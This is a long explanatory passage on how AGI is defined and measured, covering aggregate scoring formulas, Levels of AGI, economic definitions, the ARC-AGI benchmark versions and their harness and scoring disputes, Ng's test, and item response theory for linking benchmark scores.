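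Using the average assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Sometimes it does, but a system that forgets everything overnight can't make up for that by being better at algebra. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 but zero for long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

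Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a different total that penalises uneven scores. It uses a family of averages. If the ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, written as fractions of 1, then

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull close to zero. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over the range from p = −1 to p = 1 and uses the result as the "coherence" score.

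| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI on this measure, but more than halfway by the ordinary average. (Fourati used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0 because it scored 0 for long-term memory storage. The table gives 16 per cent because Fourati replaces every 0 with one in a million so that the formula still works. With the same replacement, the system with nine scores of 90 per cent gets a geometric mean of 23 per cent and a coherence score of about 34.

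The choice of one in a million affects the results, although Fourati considers it too small to do so. With one in a thousand instead, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 29 per cent. If GPT-5 had earned 1 per cent of the marks for long-term memory storage instead of none, its ordinary average would have risen by a tenth of a point and its coherence score by about twelve points, to 36 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues scored each ability in whole points out of ten, which is too coarse to distinguish 0 from 1 per cent.

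Fourati supports the measure by noting that it gives GPT-5 24 per cent, close to the 18 per cent that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and gives GPT-4 7 per cent, close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models, each compared with a different benchmark, and 20 per cent on one scale needn't mean the same as 20 per cent on another. The underlying complaint about averages is still right.

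The way of combining scores affects how close GPT-5 seems to AGI, but not whether any system is AGI under the definition. With a pass mark of 100, a system needs full marks for every ability, so the average, the geometric mean and the minimum must all be 100. The method can change whether a system passes only if somebody lowers the pass mark. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a lower mark in its forecast, a score above 95. Khoja, one of the definition's 33 authors, put the chance of a public model reaching it at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. A system could score 96 with only 6 out of 10 for long-term memory storage. Requiring at least 9 out of 10 for every ability would also allow small failures, but would rule out a large failure in any one ability.

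### Levels of AGI

Some definitions replace the single threshold with grades. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates systems by performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks they do that well.

Morris and colleagues call a system "Emerging" if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" if it reaches at least the 90th, "Exceptional" if it reaches at least the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A narrow system can earn a grade on a single task, so the chess computer Deep Blue is "Exceptional Narrow AI". A general system has to reach the grade on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT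 and its competitors "Emerging AGI".

Grading AGI by level lets people keep their different definitions and still understand one another. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's view, that large language models already are AGI, at the "Emerging" level. They match Legg's definition with "Competent" and the one in OpenAI's charter with "Exceptional". Two people who disagreed about whether ChatGPT was AGI may have had different levels in mind.

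"Competent AGI" is harder to reach than it sounds, because the comparison class changes with the task. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. Testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, its tax advice with that of tax advisers, and its Hungarian translations with those of people who can translate Hungarian. No human being does most cognitive tasks as well as the median person skilled in each. (Forrester's "competent AGI", which works in one domain under close supervision, is a far lower standard with the same name.)

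Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark, because they wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to help design one. They also declined to say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expected it to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people's abilities also vary from task to task. A system that matched skilled adults on 92 tasks out of 100 would be "Competent AGI" if the required share were 90 per cent, but not if it were 95.

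Nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do, so Morris and colleagues argue for a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. This makes it harder for companies to train a system for the test. But while the list is unfinished and the share of tasks a system must pass is unknown, a sceptic can keep adding tasks until the system fails. Morris and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, arguing that at some point the remaining failures will be so specialised or unusual that they make no practical difference. They don't say who should decide when that point has come.

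They also left open whether the people a system is compared with may use tools. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they suggested comparing it with a driver who has modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. They measured autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts independently. A system could therefore be AGI even if people never let it act alone.

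Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, restate these grades and add five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. The objection seems fair, because a system that matched skilled adults on 40 per cent of all cognitive tasks wouldn't be general, but calling it "narrow" would put it in the same category as a spelling checker.

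### Measuring faculties instead of tasks

DeepMind researchers, including Legg and Morris, later worked on the missing benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

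This list has the same number of faculties as the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but divides them differently. It has separate faculties for attention, metacognition and social cognition, but none for mathematics or literacy, which make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. A system with excellent mathematics and poor social skills would therefore look better on Hendrycks and colleagues' list than on this one. Both groups drew on decades of psychological research, so that research evidently doesn't determine a single list.

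Burnell and colleagues say that earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to the system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, testers would then calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, with no total and no pass mark. The tasks should be private to prevent contamination, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results.

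Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being as good as a typical person. Burnell and colleagues describe a system with this profile as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, the proportion would be 0.5^10, or about one person in a thousand. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion is higher. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in eleven.

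The comparison group has also changed since 2023, from adults skilled at each task to adults with a secondary education. This makes little difference for the 2026 tests, which are meant for basic faculties such as attention and memory. Nearly all adults use these faculties, so the two groups are almost the same. The change would lower the standard a lot for specialised work such as translating Hungarian, which most adults can't do at all.

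So far this is a plan for a test. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the profiles they published describe three hypothetical systems. They call their list a starting point and are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit it.

### Are human tests valid for machines?

A psychologist can learn a lot from a short test because human abilities come in familiar combinations. Someone who can hold a long list of digits in mind usually has a good working memory for other things too. But a machine might remember the digits by a method that doesn't help it with anything else. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many human tests might not be valid for computers and that researchers should check before using them.

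*Unsocial Intelligence* reviews objections to the psychology behind the tests, specifically to the idea of a single general factor in human intelligence. Factor analysis shows that scores rise and fall together, but several causes could produce that pattern. Critics also complain of circularity, because psychologists check intelligence tests against other intelligence tests. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence "is what the tests test". If psychologists dispute what the scores mean even for people, giving the tests to machines won't make the meaning clearer.

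Khoja and Hiscott describe a case in which a human test seems to measure the wrong thing when given to AI models. Raven's Progressive Matrices is an IQ test in which people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Top models did worse than most people when they saw the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the same problems described in words, which put them ahead of most people. In another experiment, an engineer enlarged the ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' scores dropped sharply. Nearly everyone who takes Raven's test can see the shapes, so differences between people's scores mostly reflect reasoning, whereas these models' scores seem to have depended largely on how well they could perceive the images.

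Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They test many narrow abilities separately, so they don't have to infer everything from one score, and they usually treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They recommend rephrasing questions or using similar new ones to catch models that were trained on the originals. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one area masks a weakness in another. For example, a model might keep weeks of conversation in its working memory because it can't store anything permanently, or search the internet because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training.

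It is hard to decide what counts as a contortion. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step is using its writing to support its logic, but few people would deduct marks for that, since people do long division on paper in much the same way. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. But they admit that a history test with internet access measures searching rather than memory, and they recommend deciding test by test. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that these choices can matter as much as the questions.

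None of this proves that the scores mean the same thing for machines as for people. The best evidence would be that systems with better cognitive profiles also do better at real work. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish that link, and that a profile should not replace testing a system on the job it is meant to do.

### Economically valuable work

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be "highly autonomous" and do better than people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues praise this definition for not depending on how a system works inside and for suggesting a way to measure AGI. It also requires AGI to be autonomous, while most definitions leave that open.

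But "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose that an economy has 40 office workers who earn $60,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 each, and that an AI outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual ones. The AI outperforms people at 57 per cent of the work if work is measured by wages ($2.4 million out of $4.2 million), but at only 40 per cent if it is measured by jobs. Whether this AI is AGI therefore depends on how work is measured, which the charter doesn't specify.

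The charter also doesn't say whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't intend it to, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also worry that a definition based on economic value implies that the system must be in use. Laws or ethical concerns might keep people from using a capable system, so Morris and colleagues would count what it could do if it were allowed to.

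Other economic definitions use money as the pass mark. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. He called the goal "artificial capable intelligence" rather than AGI. The pass mark is exact, but Morris and colleagues find the task narrower than OpenAI's definition and see a risk in having an AI pursue only profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a sign of AGI, including the $100 billion threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

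The Nilsson Employment Test measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Like any measure of human work, it must specify which year's jobs it covers. If it covers the jobs of 2025, testers in 2040 may find hardly anyone who still does bookkeeping the way people did in 2025, so they would need a record of the tasks and how well people did them.

The Remote Labor Index keeps this kind of record for one part of the economy. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes it as a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, each with a paid professional's finished work. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The professional's work stays on file, so the comparison class will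 be the same in ten years even if freelancers get better or leave the trade.

The best automation rate was 2.5 per cent when the index launched. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent in 2026, with results available for 218 of the 240 projects. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. These rates are low compared with models' scores in mathematics, and a system could easily count as AGI under an economic or a cognitive definition but not both. However, the index covers only remote freelance work and has no pass mark for AGI.

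### Do definitions of AGI encode values?

*Unsocial Intelligence* objects that every definition of AGI involves values, and it gives examples. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, and so treats other work as less valuable. Leaving out physical tasks ranks mental abilities above physical ones. Testing one system at a time assumes that intelligence belongs to individuals rather than groups. When Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the "most important parts" of AGI, they implied that the models' weaknesses, such as arithmetic and factual accuracy, mattered less.

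The objection applies to definitions meant to be neutral. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. *Unsocial Intelligence* replies that these goals might need different languages, and that anyone who calls a standard "useful" should say for whom. Even agreeing to measure something favours large institutions, which can use the numbers to coordinate and automate their decisions.

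A definition of AGI can't avoid value judgments, as researchers who have proposed definitions partly concede. Morris and colleagues ask for tasks that people value broadly, including socially and artistically, which is also why they wanted outsiders to help design the benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and they leave economic value to other researchers. These answers only change which values go into a definition.

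A definition can reflect value judgements and still be precise enough to test. The legal alcohol limit for drivers depends on how a country weighs safety against convenience, but the police can still measure whether a driver is over it. *Unsocial Intelligence* asks people to make value judgements openly so that others can disagree with them, and doesn't treat the judgements themselves as a flaw. For example, if a definition lists ten abilities and their weights, someone who thinks care work matters more than quick reactions can dispute the list.

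### What could change without changing the standard?

The table shows how far each definition settles the six choices.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten cognitive abilities | Cognitive tasks, not listed | Economically valuable work, not listed |
| People | Well-educated adult, no year | Adults skilled at each task, no year | "Humans", no year |
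| Combining scores | Equal weights | Share of tasks at each grade | Not stated |
| Pass mark | 100 | "Most" tasks, share undecided | "Most" work |
| Tools | Some count as workarounds | Undecided | Not stated |
| Autonomy | No requirement | Separate scale | Required |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the questions to change. Testers can replace every question without changing the standard, as long as the new ones test the same abilities to the same depth. They can also change the weights, provided that every ability keeps a positive weight and the pass mark stays at 100, because a system would still need full marks on every ability to pass. Lowering the pass mark to 95, adding an ability such as cookery, or replacing "well-educated" with "average" would change what a system has to be able to do.

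Renaming the grades in Levels of AGI does not change the standard. Morris and colleagues renamed the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but the requirement is still the 99th percentile. Adding tasks, which they planned for, can change the standard. If a system must meet the requirement on 90 per cent of tasks and all the new tasks are of a kind that is hard for machines, the same system can drop a grade without getting any worse. To keep the standard where it was, testers have to add tasks in roughly the same mix as before. They also have to settle the required share of tasks, which will be easier to do fairly before they know how a particular system has scored.

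Statisticians applying the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter could switch from surveys to payroll records and still measure the same thing. But if OpenAI counted wages one year and hours the next, or moved from the jobs of 2025 to those of 2035, it would be applying a new standard even though the charter's wording stayed the same.

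## Can a benchmark be revised and still be useful?

Testers sometimes have to replace a benchmark's questions even though the standard hasn't changed, because the questions stop being useful. One cause is saturation, when the best systems score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. On a test of 120 puzzles, for example, scores of 98 and 99 per cent are about one puzzle apart, which could be luck. Another cause is contamination. Once a test is online, its questions and people's discussions of the answers are likely to end up in the training data of later models, even if nobody cheats.

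Fixing a test in advance stops people from choosing one that favors a particular system, but it also gives companies time to tune their systems to it. Andrew Ng points out in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that almost all current benchmarks use questions chosen in advance, so AI teams end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that does best on a well-known test. Even if none of the versions has seen the questions, the winner's score will probably overstate how well it does on other questions, because it won partly by luck.

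The organisers of the ARC-AGI series respond by bringing out a new version as AI systems catch up with the old one.

### Chollet's definition and the first version

The series began in 2019, when François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) explains the underlying distinction between skill and intelligence. A skill is a way of reaching a particular goal under known conditions, and programmers can build it into a system, as they did with chess. Intelligence is the ability to create new skills under unfamiliar conditions. If two players become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the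 ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Each puzzle in version 1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. Suppose the first pair has a blue L on the left of one grid and a reversed L on the right of the other. The second pair does the same with a red staircase, and the third with some scattered green dots. The solver should work out that the rule is "flip left to right" and apply it to a new grid. Every cell has to be correct, and the solver gets two attempts. Many of the real puzzles are harder, but knowing a lot of facts doesn't help, because the rules rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes.

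AI did badly on the benchmark for five years. The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, and the winner in 2024 solved 53.5 per cent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5 per cent. Pfister and Jud put the computing cost at about $346,000. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, but wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI" and proposed a new version.

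That looks like moving the goalposts, and the benchmark's name makes it look worse. Chollet had called it ARC, and *ARC Prize 2025* explains that it became ARC-AGI only to avoid confusion with other benchmarks called ARC. Anyone who thought the new name meant that a passing system would be AGI had reason to feel cheated. But Chollet let o3's score stand. He accepted that it showed a new ability in AI to adapt to unfamiliar problems, but denied that this amounted to AGI.

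### Version 2 and a new kind of overfitting

Version 2, launched in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but needed longer chains of reasoning, such as several rules applied in sequence. A typical puzzle now took people several minutes instead of about 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent by itself in late 2025, and 54 per cent with a harness from the company Poetiq that had the model check and refine its answers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles in December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent with a system that runs offline.

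Long before then, ARC Prize had begun to doubt what such scores meant. Keeping the test puzzles secret protects against ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning the general principle. But the secret puzzles were very similar in kind to the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a company could exploit this similarity by having a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, checking the answers automatically, and training the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, the model may have practised nearly every kind of puzzle.

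The organisers' evidence comes from their test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store each colour as a number, and the testers gave the model only the numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's code. This is strong evidence that Gemini had met ARC puzzles in training. It is much weaker evidence that the score overstates the model's ability, since a model that recognises the format may also be good at the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* says the organisers can't tell whether any company trained on ARC puzzles on purpose. But a model that has practised on a million similar puzzles has a skill, in Chollet's sense, and the benchmark was supposed to measure how well a system manages without one.

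### Version 3

Version 3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys to press. ARC Prize wanted to test whether a system can explore, set its own goal and plan, none of which the older puzzles required. It released three preview games in July 2025, when no competition entry had solved even a quarter of version 2's private puzzles, so it wasn't revising the benchmark because a system had passed it.

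The designers also tried to make practice less useful. Version 2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas version 3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different. The designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Scoring depends on how many moves the system needs compared with a person who is also playing for the first time. For each level, the score is roughly

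(human moves / AI moves)².

A system that needs 20 moves where the person needed 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. At the launch in March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. Astra's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, followed in September.

ARC Prize had changed the scoring in April, three weeks after the launch. The formula originally compared a system with the second-best of about ten human players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level a player's blind first choice could rule out the shortest route, so a lucky player set a target that skill alone couldn't reach. The organisers switched to the median of the players who finished the level. They also let a system earn slightly more than full marks on one level to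 make up for a weak score on another.

Both changes made the benchmark easier after the first results were in. But they raised scores by only about half a point, and every model was so far from passing that no verdict changed. The new rule does affect how to interpret Astra's result. Astra beat the median player on nearly every level, using about half as many moves on average, but the second-best player would have been harder to beat.

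### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize originally intended to give every model the same bare interface, reasoning that a future AGI shouldn't need special help with new tasks. A harness built at Duke University provided good evidence for this policy. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. Its builders had evidently put some of their own understanding of particular games into the harness.

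OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised a different objection. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, neither of which contains any knowledge of the games. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

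Astra's full results suggest that memory explains most of the gap between its two scores. With the standard harness, the model scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, it scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

People who play these games can remember why they made their last move, so the second harness seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since each gets the same interface and has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize now reports both scores. Readers still need to compare scores from the same harness, and many didn't. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage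 compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the second harness with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard one. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement on Sol's score.

The choice of harness also affects which model looks best. Faisal reports that in December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with its provider's harness and 70.3 with the standard one, on which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2. Systems built specially for the games can run on far less hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system that fits on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. ARC Prize wouldn't treat that score as a sign of general intelligence, because the system's designers knew what kind of test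 it would face.

### How easy are the tasks for people?

ARC Prize (2026) launched version 3 with the words "Humans score 100%". This means that at least two of the people who tried each game, usually about ten, finished it, not that an ordinary person finishes every game. ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42 per cent) succeeded. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

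ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. The online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from ARC Prize's data that the average participant solved at most 53 per cent of the puzzles used to score commercial models. According to the post, probably no one person has ever solved them all.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
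| Task | Find the rule behind a few grids | The same, with more steps | Learn a game without instructions |
| Early AI score | About 20% (2020) | 24% (2025 competition) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Later AI score | 87.5% (December 2024) | 91.25% (December 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |
| Average person | 64% | At most 53% | 48% |

(The human averages for versions 1 and 3 are for public tasks, and the AI scores are for hidden ones, so the comparison is rough.)

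The rule of two successes also lets in some tasks that are hard for most people. If only one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers finish it is

1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 26%.

A forum user called momom2 was too harsh in calling the comparison of 100 per cent with less than 1 per cent "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had chosen the measure that gave the result they wanted. ARC Prize published the rule and much of the data, and a gap between roughly half and less than 1 per cent is still very large. The human figures may also be too low, because testers received a fixed fee and only $5 for each game they finished, and half of the failed attempts lasted under six minutes. But "solvable by some people" would have been more accurate than "easy for people", and Chollet's account of when AGI has arrived depends on the word "easy".

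### Do the puzzles reward search?

Pfister and Jud, whose institute hosted two of the early ARC competitions, think the puzzles of version 1 test something much narrower than intelligence. Every rule combines a small number of known operations, such as "mirror", "recolour" and "move", and a solver can check a guess against the example pairs before submitting it. A computer can therefore try combinations until one fits. With 100 operations there are 100 million possible sequences of four, few enough for a computer to try. Pfister and Jud argue that o3 did something similar with enormous computing power. They add that in most of life nobody supplies the list of operations, and people can't test a decision before they make it.

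The scores support part of this. The 2020 winner used brute-force search and solved only about a fifth of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a search program with no neural network that solved 13.33 per cent of version 2's public puzzles, taking about 30 seconds on each. Better systems may search too, but they need a good sense of which guesses to try first, and that may be a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

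In version 3, extra moves lower the score, which penalizes trying things at random. The designers also aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. But thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes down a game's rules as a program, corrects the program when the game does something unexpected, and then uses it to plan moves. This is still search, but the model first has to discover what the operations are, which Pfister and Jud said the older puzzles didn't require. Their wider complaint still applies, since ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

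### When would the revisions stop?

In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when making tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". *ARC Prize 2025* adopts this rule as the method behind the whole series. The rule fixes how to produce a test but not which tasks to use, so ARC Prize can replace every puzzle without changing what would count as AGI.

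AI systems can fail tasks that people can do, and ARC Prize was able to make such tasks in early 2026. Its staff tested 414 candidate games on members of the public, and 135 met their standard for being solvable by people. The best AI scored 0.5 per cent on the private games they used for scoring.

Passing is harder to establish, because people can only fail to find a task, not show that none exists. Suppose designers make 300 serious attempts and all fail. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the true success rate is probably below 1 per cent. "Impossible" could then mean a success rate below some agreed level. But the calculation covers only the kinds of task those designers think of. A team that had made only grid puzzles might have given up in 2025, a few months before somebody else thought of games.

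Chollet doesn't say who has to look for tasks that people can do and the system can't, or for how long. ARC Prize has the most experience, but it exists to run these benchmarks, so it has a reason to keep finding such tasks. A company that wants to announce AGI has a reason to stop looking early. An open bounty would be better than relying on either. Anyone could submit a task within a set period, say a year, and collect a reward if most of a random group of adults could do it and the system couldn't.

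Even then, a single success might not mean much. Dogs can follow a scent that people can't, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, there may always be some visual trick that people see through at once but a machine does not. Unless the rule specifies which kinds of task count, a very capable system could fail it forever. Some people may also find the rule too easy to pass, since a system could do everything that regular people find easy and still be unable to do an engineer's job.

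The revisions are limited by the requirement that regular people find the tasks easy. ARC Prize therefore can't respond to Astra by setting research mathematics, as a determined sceptic could. The next version will show whether ARC Prize keeps to this requirement. In September, it said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, and Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely have an idea that is new to the world, but they do invent things on a smaller scale, such as a game to keep a bored child quiet or a way to carry shopping when the bag breaks. If version 4 tests that sort of invention, it will keep to Chollet's rule. If only gifted people can do the tasks, ARC Prize will have raised the standard for AGI.

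### Ng's test

Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test goes further than ARC Prize by having no fixed tasks. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, to do on a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. The candidate doesn't learn what the work is until the test begins. For example, the judge might train the candidate to answer calls for a call centre, then give feedback as the candidate takes calls. A machine passes if it does the job as well as the professional.

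No company can train on a task that nobody has thought of yet, so contamination is much less of a problem than with a published test. Ng's test also measures learning on the job, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure, though Ng compares the machine with skilled professionals instead of regular people.

The weakness of Ng's test is that one job is a small sample. A machine that could do 70 per cent of office jobs would have a 70 per cent chance of passing if the judge picked one at random, but only a 17 per cent chance of passing on five unrelated jobs (0.7^5). Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must do before people call it AGI.

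The judge can also strongly influence the result through the choice of job, such as by picking one that depends on memory for a machine known to forget things, or data entry to help it pass. Ng could limit this by having several judges write down jobs before they know which system will be tested, then drawing lots. He would also have to say how to measure whether two people's work is equally good. That is easy when the measure is the number of calls answered, but hard when it is how well somebody calmed an angry customer. Because the jobs change every time, a machine that passes in 2027 and one that fails in 2028 may have faced work of very different difficulty.

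## How can results from old and new tests be compared?

Exam boards face the same problem that Ng's test raises. They write new questions every year, and the new paper is always a little easier or harder than the last, but universities still want to compare students who sat different papers. Exam boards solve this by linking, which means using shared questions or test-takers to place scores from different tests on one scale.

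Suppose an exam board repeats ten of last year's questions. If this year's students do as well as last year's on those ten but worse on the rest, the paper has probably become harder and the students are about as good as before. Or the board can ask some students to sit both papers.

Reusing old questions in a new test is risky for AI because of contamination. Giving both tests to the same test-takers works better for AI models than for people. A student who takes a second test may be tired or may have learned something from the first, whereas a stored copy of a model can take a new test years later with the same abilities. But testers need access to the old model, and companies withdraw models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

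### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychologists often link tests with item response theory, which uses a formula for the chance that someone answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates people of different ability. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The formula can also describe a whole test, with P as the expected score.

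The table gives the expected scores of four systems on an old test with b = 0 and a new one with b = 2. Both tests have a = 1.

| Ability (θ) | Old test (b = 0) | New test (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% |

The systems with abilities of 2 and 4 score 88 and 98 per cent on the old test, only 10 points apart, but they are 38 points apart on the new one. The results are still consistent, because the same two ability values explain all four scores.

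Suppose that system A has taken only the old test and scored 73 per cent, system B has taken only the new test and scored 27 per cent, and system C has taken both, scoring 88 per cent on the old test and 50 per cent on the new one. By the formula, C's ability is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and equal to the new test's difficulty, so the new test is 2 units harder. A is 1 unit above the old test's difficulty and B is 1 unit below the new test's, which puts both at θ = 1. A and B are therefore equally able, even though A's percentage score is much higher.

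### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) wrote the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full set would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. They left out models with three scores or fewer, because the method needs plenty of overlap. They then adjusted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope (their terms for θ, b and a) until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the real scores.

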